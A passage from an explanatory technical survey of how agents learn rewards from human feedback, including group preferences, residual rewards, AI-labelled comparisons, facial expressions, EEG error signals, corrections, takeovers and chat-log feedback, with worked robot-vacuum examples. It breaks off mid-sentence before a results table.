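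Ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning tried both this program and ordinary pairwise comparison, in varying order. They taught Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, to move to the right, with 21 minutes of feedback time for each program. Nine of the ten recorded more preferences with groups, and the average increase was 86.7%. The error rate, measured against the task's true reward, was 10.8% with groups and 12.8% with pairs. Groups led to the better robot in seven of the ten sessions. The average score was 1,043 with groups and 648 with pairs, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant.

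This is one of the few savings that researchers have measured with real people training an agent. Still, the 86.7% overstates the gain in information, because several recorded preferences come from a single judgement, so one wrong judgement produces several wrong pairs.

Kompatscher and colleagues compared group preferences with pairwise ones in six simulated tasks, giving each method the same number of preferences. When an algorithm picked the groups, the agents did significantly worse than with pairs (p = 0.035). When a simulated user picked them, the agents did somewhat better than with pairs, though this could be chance (p = 0.078). The simulated user chose groups by their true average reward, which a real user can only estimate by looking at the clips. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on how well the user explores the chart.

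Giving feedback on groups also took more mental effort. Participants rated the group-based program as more efficient and more useful than pairwise comparison, but harder to use. The participant whose robot scored highest called pairwise comparison quick and less cognitively demanding. Each participant spent half an hour learning the two programs, but only 21 minutes giving feedback with each. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend fewer than 200 clips per round and well-trained, attentive users. The approach suits an expert with little time better than an owner who wants to answer a few questions about a robot vacuum.

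The time saved also varies with the task. The researchers themselves taught Hopper a double backflip with 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes, or 2 seconds each. Teaching another robot to do the splits took 616 preferences in 40 minutes, or 3.9 seconds each, about the same rate as Christiano and colleagues' pairwise comparisons for a single backflip.

### Correcting a rough reward

An agent that starts from nothing uses up many answers on facts that a designer could have written down, such as that a robot's hand should move towards the object. In *Residual Reward Models*, the agent starts with a rough reward $r_0$ and uses people's answers only to learn a correction $r'$:

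$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+r'\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big)$$

The sum goes into the Bradley-Terry formula as usual. The rough reward stays fixed, and the correction for each step lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose the vacuum's manufacturer supplies a rough reward for floor coverage, worth 0.5 for crossing the rug, 0.4 for going round it and 0 for stopping. The vacuum cleans sensibly from the first day, except that it crosses the rug and jams its brush. The owner's answers only have to teach it a correction for crossing of, say, −0.8, which brings the total to −0.3. If the rough reward for crossing were 5, no permitted correction could make going round score higher, so the method scales down rough rewards that vary too widely.

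A more obvious approach is to train a reward model on demonstrations and then continue training it on comparisons. On a button-pressing task with a robot arm, this reached only 20% success, while adding a correction to the same reward reached 100%. The researchers found that the pre-trained model almost stopped changing as soon as training switched to comparisons.

Five volunteers tested the idea by giving 400 answers per training run about a simulated arm opening a window. The rough reward was just the distance between the hand and the object. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, which received the same number of answers but no rough reward. The test did not measure how many answers a user could skip.

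These volunteers sometimes preferred the clip with the lower total reward, even though they saw each clip's true total. Those totals wouldn't be available in a task without a known reward. The success rate counts only opened windows, so it doesn't measure whether the arm moved the way the volunteers liked.

The direct evidence for fewer answers comes from simulated labellers. When the researchers cut the number of answers per run from 5,000 to 500, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60%, while agents with a hand-written or AI-written rough reward still succeeded at least 85% of the time. A rough reward also gave some protection against mistakes. The researchers reversed a fixed share of the simulated answers on the button task and measured how often the trained arm succeeded:

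| Source of the rough reward | 10% of answers wrong | 15% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| Written by hand | 99% | 46% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 91% | 49% |
| Learned from demonstrations | 47% | 29% |

These error rates are realistic, since the experts in Kompatscher and colleagues' study were wrong about 11 to 13% of the time. But people tend to make mistakes on close comparisons, while the simulated mistakes fell on easy and hard pairs alike.

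Somebody has to supply the rough reward, and if it is a bad one, the user may have to answer more questions. GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote a reward that gave a two-legged walking robot half the maximum score for standing still. The robot learned more slowly with it than with a simple penalty for leaning over. The researchers also tried reversing the sign of a good rough reward. On the button task, the agent still reached 100% success, because the correction network receives the rough reward as an input and can learn that low values are good. When the arm had to unlock a door, it learned more slowly with the reversed reward than with no rough reward.

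### Letting a model answer

One way to ask users for less is to get some of the answers from another person or a program. In SURF, a method Kadokawa and colleagues used for comparison, the reward model labels new pairs when its confidence is high. This takes no effort from the user, but the new labels can only repeat the reward model's existing predictions, including its mistakes. In Kadokawa and colleagues' simulations, SURF needed more answers than DAPPER.

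GUIDE, a 2024 method, applies a similar idea to live training. It learns to imitate the trainer's continuous feedback so that training can continue without them. Knox and Stone had earlier done something comparable in Mountain Car, using a fixed model of the trainer's approval to help train an agent for 500 episodes after the trainer had left.

An imitation of the trainer's feedback reflects the trainer's judgement at the time of the training session. If the owner praised the vacuum for stopping at the rug in the first ten minutes, a model trained on that feedback will keep rewarding it for stopping, although the owner might now expect it to go round the rug. The model also can't account for behaviour that didn't occur in the session. Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models failed in this way when new agents found errors that no person was there to correct.

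A general-purpose AI model can answer without having watched the user. Kadokawa and colleagues tried this with GPT-5, which can interpret images, on the posture task from their human test. For each question, GPT-5 received three frames from each of the two clips and three from the reference clip. Such models rarely answer "can't decide" on their own, so the prompt told GPT-5 to estimate height and tilt frame by frame, run a statistical test on the estimates, and give that answer if neither quality differed significantly. Each run allowed up to 1,000 questions, which would take a person nearly two hours at seven seconds each. The figures are averages over five runs.

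| | Clips from different policies (DAPPER) | Clips from a single policy |
|---|---|---|
| Questions left undecided | 24% | 47% |
| Correct answers among the rest | 85% | 62% |
| Final distance from the target posture | 0.005 | 0.318 |

With the standard questions, GPT-5's accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the robot learned almost nothing. With the easier questions, GPT-5 was accurate enough for the robot to reach the target. Kadokawa and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and newer models may be better raters. Close pairs are hard for AI raters as well as for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 60% agreement with human raters on similar videos also suggests this.

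This test suited an AI rater because the right answer could be measured. GPT-5 had a picture of the goal and written instructions about the two qualities to check, so it was applying the researchers' standard. Comparisons are most useful to people who can't write such instructions because they can recognise a good movement but can't say what makes it good. If a vacuum's owner only tells the model to pick the better cleaning run, the choice will depend on how much weight the model gives a quiet motor compared with a spotless floor. The vacuum will then learn the model's standard of cleaning, and the owner may only find out that it differs from their own by watching the vacuum work.

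## Learning from facial expressions and brain signals

An agent that could learn from its user's reactions would spare them the work of teaching it. An owner who scowls when a robot vacuum drives onto the rug, for example, shows disapproval without pressing a button or answering a question. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a study of robot errors outside the laboratory, reports that people reacted to 97.67% of the errors they saw.

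Reactions are harder to interpret than button presses because they have no fixed meaning. Cui and colleagues point out that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Some reactions come seconds after an event, and others come before it because the person can see what is about to happen. Some last less than half a second. The person may also be reacting to something unrelated, such as a message on their phone. A system therefore has to find out what a reaction indicates before it can learn a task from it.

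### EMPATHIC's two stages

Cui and colleagues' framework, EMPATHIC, separates these two problems. In the first stage, people watch an agent whose rewards the researchers already know, and a neural network learns to predict the reward from each person's face and head movements. In the second stage, someone watches an agent whose rewards are unknown, and the network estimates them from that person's reactions. The network receives no information about the agent's situation or actions, so researchers can try it on a new task.

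The first stage only works if the people watching want what the known reward measures, so Cui and colleagues gave participants a financial stake in the agent's performance. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid of 64 squares. Each person started with $12 and paid $4 to hire the taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned them $6 for every passenger and cost them $1 for each roadblock it hit and $5 for each parked car. They held their balance in poker chips, which they exchanged for a gift card at the end.

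The researchers made the taxi drive badly. It headed for one randomly chosen type of object at a time and sometimes switched targets on the way, which they hoped would surprise people into reacting more.

In the second stage, the agent keeps a probability for each possible ranking of the rewards. Suppose the vacuum has to learn how its owner ranks crossing the rug, stopping and going round. It starts with all six possible rankings equally likely. It crosses the rug and the owner scowls. From the scowl, the network estimates a probability of 0.6 that the vacuum has just done the worst of the three things, 0.3 the middle one and 0.1 the best. The vacuum multiplies the probability of each ranking by the estimate for where that ranking places crossing, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The probability that crossing is worst rises from 0.33 to 0.6, and a second identical scowl raises it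 to 0.78. The vacuum then acts on the most probable ranking.

### How well the network read faces

Before training the network, six of the researchers tried to do its job. They watched the participants' faces beside a version of the game that hid what the objects were, and ranked the three types of object by reward. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair:

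$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 on average for random guesses. Three objects form three pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The six researchers averaged 0.21, and one scored below 0. Only the best, who scored 0.57, did significantly better than chance. Faces evidently contain usable information, but most of the researchers struggled to extract it.

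Two of the researchers also marked every smile, frown, nod and similar gesture in the recordings. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow gains, typically about a second and a half later. Smiles were common but not strongly linked to losses or gains, although several earlier systems had treated every smile as praise.

Cui and colleagues tested the network on one session per participant that they had kept out of training, and it did better than chance (p = 0.0024). This network had also learned to predict the researchers' gesture labels. Without that additional training, it still beat chance, but less clearly (p = 0.0207). Everyone in the test had also supplied training data, so the results don't show how well the network would work on new people's faces.

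Ten new people then watched the taxi live while it learned from their reactions. In nine of the ten sessions the taxi earned more than a random policy would. In seven, it ended with the highest probability on rewards that lead to the best behaviour, but it became confident in only three that passengers were best. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, Cui and colleagues had to recruit friends and run the sessions at home. They suspect the results were worse because these participants weren't paid and hadn't driven the taxi themselves first. Friends may also have reacted more openly than strangers would, or guessed what the test was about.

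In a third test, with a different task, fourteen of the original participants watched a real robot arm sort objects on a table, earning $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and losing $1 for anything else. For each of eight arm movements, the researchers averaged the network's estimates of how positive people's reactions were, over the whole movement and everyone who saw it. The ranking based on these averages agreed with the true one at a tau of 0.70 (p = 0.034), which would mean about 85% of pairs were in the right order if there had been no ties. Averaging removes a lot of noise, but a robot vacuum with one owner would have only that person's reactions to average.

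The network could predict immediate gains and losses. Cui and colleagues also trained it to predict the advantage of each action, which is how COACH interprets feedback, and several other measures of how good a decision was. None of these versions did better on new data than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect this is because a face looks almost the same from one step to the next, while the advantage can change completely.

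The network's labels also may not reflect what the person thought of the taxi's driving, because they came from what the taxi earned. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) notes a similar gap in earlier studies that tried to detect robot failures from people's reactions, none of which collected the users' own judgements for training or testing. Collecting those judgements would mean asking users for explicit feedback.

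### Teaching with a smile

Earlier projects had avoided the problem of meaning by telling people what their expressions would do. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest, in which 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, trained a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. They pressed keys to give reward and punishment. The researchers told some of them that happy and sad faces would also train the agent, but only the keys did, because reading faces accurately in real time in a museum was too hard.

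Afterwards, Li and colleagues trained a network on 498 of the visitors to predict from a trainer's face which key they had pressed. The predictions were more accurate for people who believed their faces counted, because they exaggerated their expressions. Competition between trainers also made faces more expressive. In a simulation, an agent could learn from the predicted feedback alone.

A deliberate smile of this kind is explicit feedback, just like a key press. It doesn't require hands, which could matter to someone who can't use theirs, but it still takes attention and intent. The museum results therefore don't show how well the network would interpret the expressions of someone who wasn't trying to teach. As far as Cui and colleagues know, EMPATHIC was the first system to attempt to learn from people who hadn't been told to teach or react.

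### Brain responses to errors

People can control their facial expressions more easily than their brain's response to a mistake. An *error-related potential* is a small, involuntary change in scalp voltage that occurs when someone notices an error, whether their own or a machine's. Researchers measure it by electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the head. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a dip in voltage about 80 milliseconds after a mistake in a choice task, followed by a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds.

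A single response is hard to see among the brain's other activity, so a program called a decoder learns from labelled examples to recognise it. For each action of the robot, the decoder estimates a probability p that the person perceived an error. A simple way to use this in reinforcement learning is to add a term to the ordinary reward:

$$r_{\text{total}}=r_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,(0.5-p)$$

The weight α sets how much the brain signal affects the reward. The signal lowers the reward for an action that probably looked wrong and raises it for one that probably looked right. When p is 0.5, the reward doesn't change because the decoder's output favors neither.

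When the decoder flags an action as a mistake, it is less reliable than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose the vacuum makes 20 mistakes in 100 actions, and the decoder is right 80% of the time for good and bad actions alike. It flags 16 of the 20 mistakes but also 16 of the 80 good actions, so half of its flags are wrong.

The vacuum can still learn, because the errors average out. If the decoder always gives a p of 0.2 or 0.8, the term in brackets averages +0.18 after a good action and −0.18 after a bad one. If the decoder is right only 55% of the time, the averages shrink to +0.03 and −0.03. The vacuum then needs more than 50 times as many observations to tell good actions from bad with the same confidence, and the owner has to watch every action.

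Some decoders have worked well enough to train robots live. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (2017), Kim, Kirchner and colleagues had seven people watch a simulated robot learn which action should follow each hand gesture. The decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on errors and on correct actions, was 91%. A decoder that never reported an error would score 50%. The researchers then repeated the test with a real robot. In another study that Achanccaray and colleagues review, a person watched a humanoid robot's gaze to guess which of three objects it had chosen. The person and the robot both adapted with the help of decoded error signals, and correct guesses rose from 33% to 70–90% within 10 to 40 trials.

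These tasks have few options and a clear moment when something goes wrong. There may be no such moment when a vacuum drifts towards a rug. In *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis (2022) found fewer studies that use the signal for learning than for more modest purposes, such as correcting the mistake that caused it.

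### The 2025 robot studies

Several papers from 2025 report that EEG can train a robot arm on a harder task, picking up a can and putting it down at a marked spot without hitting the objects in between. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) appeared in July. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis approved in December, has the same abstract, method and table of results, so the two describe a single experiment. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025) reported a follow-up in the same simulated setting in November.

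In all of these experiments, the researchers replayed EEG recordings through a decoder while a simulated arm practised. The decoder was typically right 70% to 90% of the time. The recordings came from a public dataset, published in 2019, of 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes, so nobody watched the simulated arm learn.

| | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward term from the EEG | 1 − p | 0.5 − p |
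| Training steps | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Success with task reward only | 0% | 22% |
| Success with EEG added | 39% | 37% at the best weight |
| Success with a detailed hand-written reward | 54% | Not tested |

The task reward covers only success and collisions. The July figures are from the last third of training. Kim, Shin and Lee describe the results with EEG as comparable to those with the detailed reward. The 15-percentage-point difference between them is hard to interpret because individual runs varied so much.

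The best weight for the signal also differed between the two experiments. In July, the highest weight tried, 0.7, gave the best results. In November, the best weight was 0.3, and at 0.5 the arm succeeded only 14% of the time, less often than without EEG. Kim, Shin and Jang think a high weight amplifies the decoder's noise and makes the arm too cautious.

A larger concern is that the 12 people whose signals were replayed never saw the simulated arm, so their brains could not have judged it. For the reward to carry information, a program would have to decide which simulated movements counted as errors and play a matching recording. Kim, Shin and Lee call the recordings time-aligned but do not explain how they matched them to the arm's movements. If a program made that decision, the experiments show that an agent can learn from error labels with a realistic amount of noise, but not that a person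 watching this arm would produce those labels.

Decoding was much less accurate in a study with new recordings. In *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals*, Omer, Ferracuti and colleagues (2025) showed ten people short videos from the viewpoint of a simulated robotic wheelchair, which hit an obstacle in a fifth of them. The decoder's accuracy ranged from 46.0% to 72.9% per person and averaged 55.7%. The abstract gives only the 72.9% figure. If accuracy here means the share of predictions that were correct, a decoder that always predicted a safe journey would have scored 80%.

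Omer and colleagues compared this with active control, in which people steer by looking at squares that flicker at different speeds. Active control had an average accuracy of 76.8%, yet they report that it avoided obstacles less often, 46% of the time against 55% for error signals. This follows from their definition of success, which requires one correct reading of an error signal but three correct steering commands in a row. For each of the ten people, the success rate for active control equals the cube of their accuracy, so the comparison looks like a calculation rather than a count of obstacles avoided. The researchers also decoded the signals after the sessions.

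Other researchers use functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines light into the head to track blood flow in the brain. Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026), in *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, also worked with recorded signals and a simulated robot. Learning improved when they used the signal to adjust the priority of stored attempts or the action values the robot was learning. They present learning from recordings as a practical choice where a live set-up is not feasible.

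### Is it free for the user?

Cui and colleagues write that an agent could use people's reactions "at no cost to the human". This is true of the reaction itself, which people would have had anyway. Capturing and interpreting it takes more:

| Study | Equipment | What participants had to do |
|---|---|---|
| EMPATHIC | Camera | Watch the agent in an isolated room, with pay tied to its earnings |
| *Why the face?* | Camera worn near the neck | Calibrate the camera, then watch 30 videos |
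| Omer and colleagues | EEG cap with eight electrodes | Watch 200 clips and press a key when they expected the robot to get past an obstacle |
| *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* | fNIRS device on the head | Sit 24 inches from a screen, rest for 20 seconds before each task, then watch or control an agent |

The equipment doesn't work for everybody. *Why the face?* (2025), which recorded people's reactions to videos of human and robot failures, had to exclude 5 of its 30 participants. Two wore large earrings that disturbed the image, and others had a badly adjusted camera or moved their heads too much during calibration. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), participants in the passive condition were also instructed to observe the agent and reflect on its performance, which is close to what a TAMER trainer does, but without pressing a button.

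Brain decoders also need examples from the person who will use them, or from enough similar people. Omer and colleagues found that their decoder worked poorly across people and needed extensive calibration for each person. Key presses in their study marked the moments for the decoder to examine, so this supposedly passive method still relied on a deliberate action. The decoders in the robot-arm experiments were trained on recordings from the other 11 people in the dataset. This would spare a new user the calibration, but other people would still have to be recorded first.

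Live trainers spend nearly all their time watching the agent, so replacing key presses with a camera or headset saves little time if they still have to watch it learn. It saves time only when people would have been watching anyway, as with passengers in a self-driving car or factory workers next to a robot.

### When people look away

The participants in EMPATHIC had nothing to look at but the agent, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that people in ordinary settings are often busy with their own tasks. An owner who is cooking doesn't react to a robot vacuum crossing the rug because they don't see it. If the owner burns the onions, the camera records a grimace that has nothing to do with the vacuum. When trainers give feedback by pressing buttons, their silence is also ambiguous, but a button press is at least about the agent.

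Distraction can also make brain signals harder to decode. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) asked people to balance a ball on a board while trying to move a cursor by imagining hand movements. The cursor went the wrong way 30% of the time. Among the 25 people in the analysis, the size and timing of the error signal did not change significantly with the difficulty of the balancing task. But a decoder trained on signals recorded while people were not balancing a ball was less accurate when they balanced a heavy one. A decoder calibrated while the user sits still may therefore work less well when they are doing something else.

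Brain signals can also become harder to interpret when people have to pay attention for a long time. Achanccaray and colleagues describe a study in which people helped a robot through a virtual maze, and the error signals of those who got bored became weaker. Most of Omer and colleagues' participants also showed signs of being less alert by the end of their session. A weak signal might mean that the robot has improved or that the person has stopped caring. The same ambiguity arises in button training when people give less praise over time.

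Reactions may also change as people get used to a robot. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) suggests that longer or repeated sessions could make errors harder to detect, because people's view of the robot changes. An owner who gasps the first time the vacuum jams on the rug may only sigh the tenth time. *Signal or 'Noise'* instead found that people made more negative remarks after repeated errors. Either change could lead a network trained on first encounters to misclassify later reactions.

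### When people know they are being read

Cui and colleagues obtained their participants' consent to be recorded but explained the purpose only afterwards. A company selling a vacuum with a camera can't do this, because the owner can't properly agree to the camera without knowing what it is for. An owner who knows may start to act for the camera, as Li and colleagues' museum visitors did when they thought their faces counted. Exaggerated expressions are easier to read, but the owner is then deliberately teaching again and has to keep it up.

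An owner may also try to manipulate the agent. This matters little if it only produces a badly trained vacuum, but Cui and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves through busy hospital corridors. One person who knew how it responds to faces could teach it to get in everyone else's way.

They also warn that someone could use the same technique to record people without their consent as they look at advertisements or political messages, to infer their beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. A home camera raises a milder version of this problem even when its owner has consented, because it also films visitors. Cui and colleagues caution that a network may misread groups that are poorly represented in its data, and the 17 people who trained EMPATHIC's network were all between 18 and 28 years old. If a vacuum misread a grandparent's frown, it could learn the wrong lesson, and the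 grandparent, who never meant to teach it anything, would have no reason to notice and correct the mistake.

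## Learning from corrections, edits and conversation

A person who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop is clearly reacting to the robot, whereas a person who frowns near it may be thinking of something else. The person pushing the arm wants to protect the laptop and may not be trying to teach the robot, but the push is still evidence of what they want because they could have left the arm alone or moved it less. A driver who takes the wheel from a self-driving car provides the same kind of evidence, as does a chatbot user who rewrites a paragraph or types "no, I meant last year's figures".

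### What the person could have done instead

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give one formula for all such cases. They treat an action as a choice from a set of options, C, and assume that people tend to choose options that make the robot behave well. The probability of choosing option c is

$$P(c\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta\,r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta\,r(\psi(c'))}}$$

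Here ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that follows from option c, and r is the total reward of that behaviour by the person's own standards. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the best. If the options are two clips and β is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The robot doesn't know r, so it gives each possible reward function a probability and updates these by Bayes' rule when the person acts.

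Suppose a robot arm is about to carry a mug past a laptop at a distance of 10 cm. The user can leave the arm alone or push it out to 20 or 30 cm. A push moves the arm at only one moment, so the robot has to work out what it implies for the rest of the movement. Jeon and colleagues describe a method that bends the planned path smoothly through the new point and keeps its endpoints fixed.

The reward is w points for every 10 cm between the arm and the laptop, minus 1 point for every 10 cm that the arm strays from its original path. The three options are worth w, 2w − 1 and 3w − 2. The robot assigns equal probability to weights of 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The table shows how likely each action is for each weight.

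| Weight on distance (w) | Leave it at 10 cm | Push to 20 cm | Push to 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The user pushes the arm out to 30 cm. The probability that w is 2 rises from 0.33 to 0.61, and the average weight rises from 1 to 1.53. The benefit of staying farther from the laptop now outweighs the penalty for the detour, so the robot will plan a wider path next time without a push. If the user had left the arm alone, the average would have fallen to 0.47. A push to 20 cm would have left the average at 1, because a user who cared a lot would probably have pushed farther and one who didn't care would probably have done nothing.

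The result depends on which options the robot believes the user had. Suppose the user was sitting down and couldn't reach beyond 20 cm. If the robot knows this, a push to 20 cm raises the average weight to 1.31. If it wrongly believes that the user could have pushed to 30 cm, the same push leaves the average unchanged. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk, since the robot never sees the user's options and has to guess them. They add that a robot with a wrong model of the person may learn a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

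The formula also leaves out the user's effort, because r covers only what the robot does. A user who dislikes the path may not push because correcting it isn't worth getting up for. Someone looking the other way doesn't push either, but a robot designed to assume that users are watching would still cut the weight to 0.47.

Jeon and colleagues fit many other kinds of behaviour into the same formula:

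| What the person did | What they could have done | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Switched the robot off | Let it carry on | Stopping there was better than what it was about to do |
| Left a carpet untrodden for months | Walked across it | People here avoid the carpet |
| Said "avoid the rug" | Given a different instruction | Routes off the rug are better |
| Pressed "bad" | Pressed "good" | The behaviour that the person expected was better |

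A robot that can learn from several kinds of feedback can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each piece of feedback depends only on the person's preferences. It can also learn from which kind the person chose. Someone who switches the robot off when they could have nudged it probably thinks a nudge would not have been enough.

### Turning one takeover into several labels

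A push changes a movement already under way, whereas in a takeover the person takes full control for a while, usually because the agent is about to fail. The agent can learn from a takeover by imitating what the person did. However, a car that learns this way from a careful driver never learns what to do in dangerous positions, because the driver takes over early and demonstrates only from safe ones.

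Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, deal with this by extending each takeover to positions that the agent never reached. In their driving simulator, the system repeats four steps:

1. It predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps, about one second, if it keeps doing what it is doing now. It draws this path on the screen.
2. If the path leads to a crash or off the road, the person takes control for the next ten steps.
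3. The system stores the person's action as an example to imitate.
4. It also goes through the first four predicted positions and records, for each of them, that the person's action is better than the one the car had chosen.

For each of these labels, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(k\,[\log\pi(\tilde s,a_{\text{person}})-\log\pi(\tilde s,a_{\text{car}})]\big)$$

where s̃ is the predicted position, k is a small constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the person's action becomes more probable relative to the car's. This is close to DPO, but there is no original model to compare with.

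The labels become less reliable as the prediction goes further ahead. Suppose the vacuum is heading for the rug and its owner steers it left. One step later, turning left would still be correct. Four steps later, the vacuum might be on the fringe, where turning left could wind the threads tighter round the brush. A short horizon leaves out the dangerous positions, while a long one includes positions where the owner would no longer choose the same action. Cai and colleagues prove an upper bound on the agent's performance loss that includes both errors. In the driving task, four steps worked best.

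They compared the method with several others, using a real person as the expert and testing the cars on new roads:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying complete demonstrations | 20,000 | 0% |
| PVP, which also learns from takeovers | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger, which decides when to ask for help | 3,200 | 45% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |

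The person driving alone succeeded 95% of the time. The predicted path on the screen may have helped the expert as well as the algorithm, so a further test with a simulated expert gives a better idea of what the labels contribute. In that test, the car succeeded 81% of the time when it used the labels and imitated the expert's actions. With imitation alone, it succeeded 42% of the time, with slightly more expert control. With the labels alone, it succeeded 4% of the time.

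Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows the best action and carries it out accurately. A nervous driver who swerves to avoid a plastic bag would give the car a bad example to imitate and four wrong labels. They also ran all their experiments in simulation, where mistakes do no real harm.

The figure of 2,900 steps understates the person's work, because they also had to watch the predicted path and be ready to act during the other 7,100 steps of training, when the car drove itself. The session took only 12 minutes, but takeovers, like facial expressions, save time only for people who would be watching anyway, such as a safety driver in a test car.

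### What people choose to try

People also show their interests when they explore what a new machine can do. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) asked 25 people to design signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps people find things around a room. Participants chose from 5,192 videos for its screen, 867 sounds and 2,125 head movements to show, for example, that Kuri was searching or had found an item.

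Participants could switch freely between two ways of working. They could answer questions by picking the best of three options, which is explicit feedback, or search a list of up to a hundred options and try on the robot any that looked interesting.

| | Picking the best of three | Searching and trying out |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 15 | 73 |
| Seconds per choice | 27 | 9 |
| Total time per person | 6 min 55 s | 10 min 54 s |

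This is a rare comparison of explicit and naturally occurring feedback from the same people in the same session. Trying things out produced nearly five times as many choices as picking the best of three, and people chose to spend longer on it. Each of those choices is weaker evidence of preference, though, because a person may try out a sound from curiosity alone, without comparing it with others. Participants also often tried behaviours unrelated to the signal they were designing.

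Dennler and colleagues therefore used the trials to learn which differences between behaviours matter to people, rather than treating a trial as a sign of approval. A network turns each behaviour into a list of numbers, its features. Training takes two behaviours that a person tried and one they ignored, and moves the features of the first two closer to each other than to those of the third. It does the same with two ignored behaviours and one the person tried.

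To test the features, the researchers asked 42 new people to rank behaviours in groups of five and fitted a simple model of each person's preferences to the answers. They did this for videos, sounds and head movements, with feature lists of five different lengths. Features that used the trials came closest to people's preferences in 13 of the 15 tests. The researchers also measured how well a larger network could predict people's choices. Here the same features were best for videos and sounds, but for head movements a network with random weights did just as well.

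The new users still had to rank behaviours, so the trials made explicit feedback more efficient but did not replace it. There may also be fewer trials to learn from as users gain experience. Dennler and colleagues expect people who already know a robot to explore less, because they have found the behaviours they like.

### Complaints and thanks in chat logs

Chatbot users who don't get the answer they wanted often say so, because the chatbot may then do better. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. They sometimes call these messages "explicit" because the wording refers openly to the answer, but the feedback is still naturally occurring, since nobody asked for it and the user mainly wants a better answer.

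One of them read 300 conversations, of which 223 remained after they removed offensive ones and those not in English. Of these, 77 contained feedback, 101 cases in all:

| What the user does | Example | Cases | Possible use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats or rephrases the request | "Actually, I wanted…" | 37 | Prefer the second answer to the first |
| Asks for something missing | "Are you sure?" | 24 | Add the missing part |
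| Says what is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted you to…" | 18 | Rewrite the answer as the user asks |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 | Make the answer less likely |
| Thanks or praises the model | "Thank you!" | 9 | Imitate the answer |

Because a million conversations are too many to read by hand, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to find feedback, giving it these five categories. In the 223 conversations, it marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. Its precision was 43% (the share of marked passages that were feedback) and its recall was 58% (the share of real feedback that it found). Many of the mistakes were debatable. The categories mattered a great deal. When the instructions simply asked for signs of satisfaction, the model marked 693 passages, and none of them matched the human labels.

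Liu and colleagues later labelled every user message in about a hundred conversations. This was a harder test than the earlier one, in which most messages were already known to contain feedback. With their improved instructions, GPT-4o-mini had 61% precision but only 36% recall, so it missed nearly two thirds of the feedback. They also note that a complaint may be about an answer before the most recent one. This is another case of the credit assignment problem, which their method ignores.

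Edits are easier to find than complaints. If a user rewrites a chatbot's paragraph and keeps the result, the two versions form a preference pair, and the differences between them show which words the user objected to. Jeon and colleagues treat improved robot movements as preference pairs too. Accepting a code suggestion is also a choice, since the programmer could have rejected it or typed something else, but it doesn't show what a better suggestion would have been.

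### Does training on this feedback help?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran their search over the whole collection and found 173,859 examples of feedback. They then trained three small language models on 8,448 answers that users had thanked or praised. A human judge compared 100 pairs of answers for each model and preferred the trained version to the original in 69% to 81.5% of pairs, depending on the model.

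The originals had never learned to hold a conversation, so training on almost any chat log might have improved them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by training the largest of the three models on the same number of randomly chosen chats. The table shows how often three automatic judges preferred each trained version to the original:

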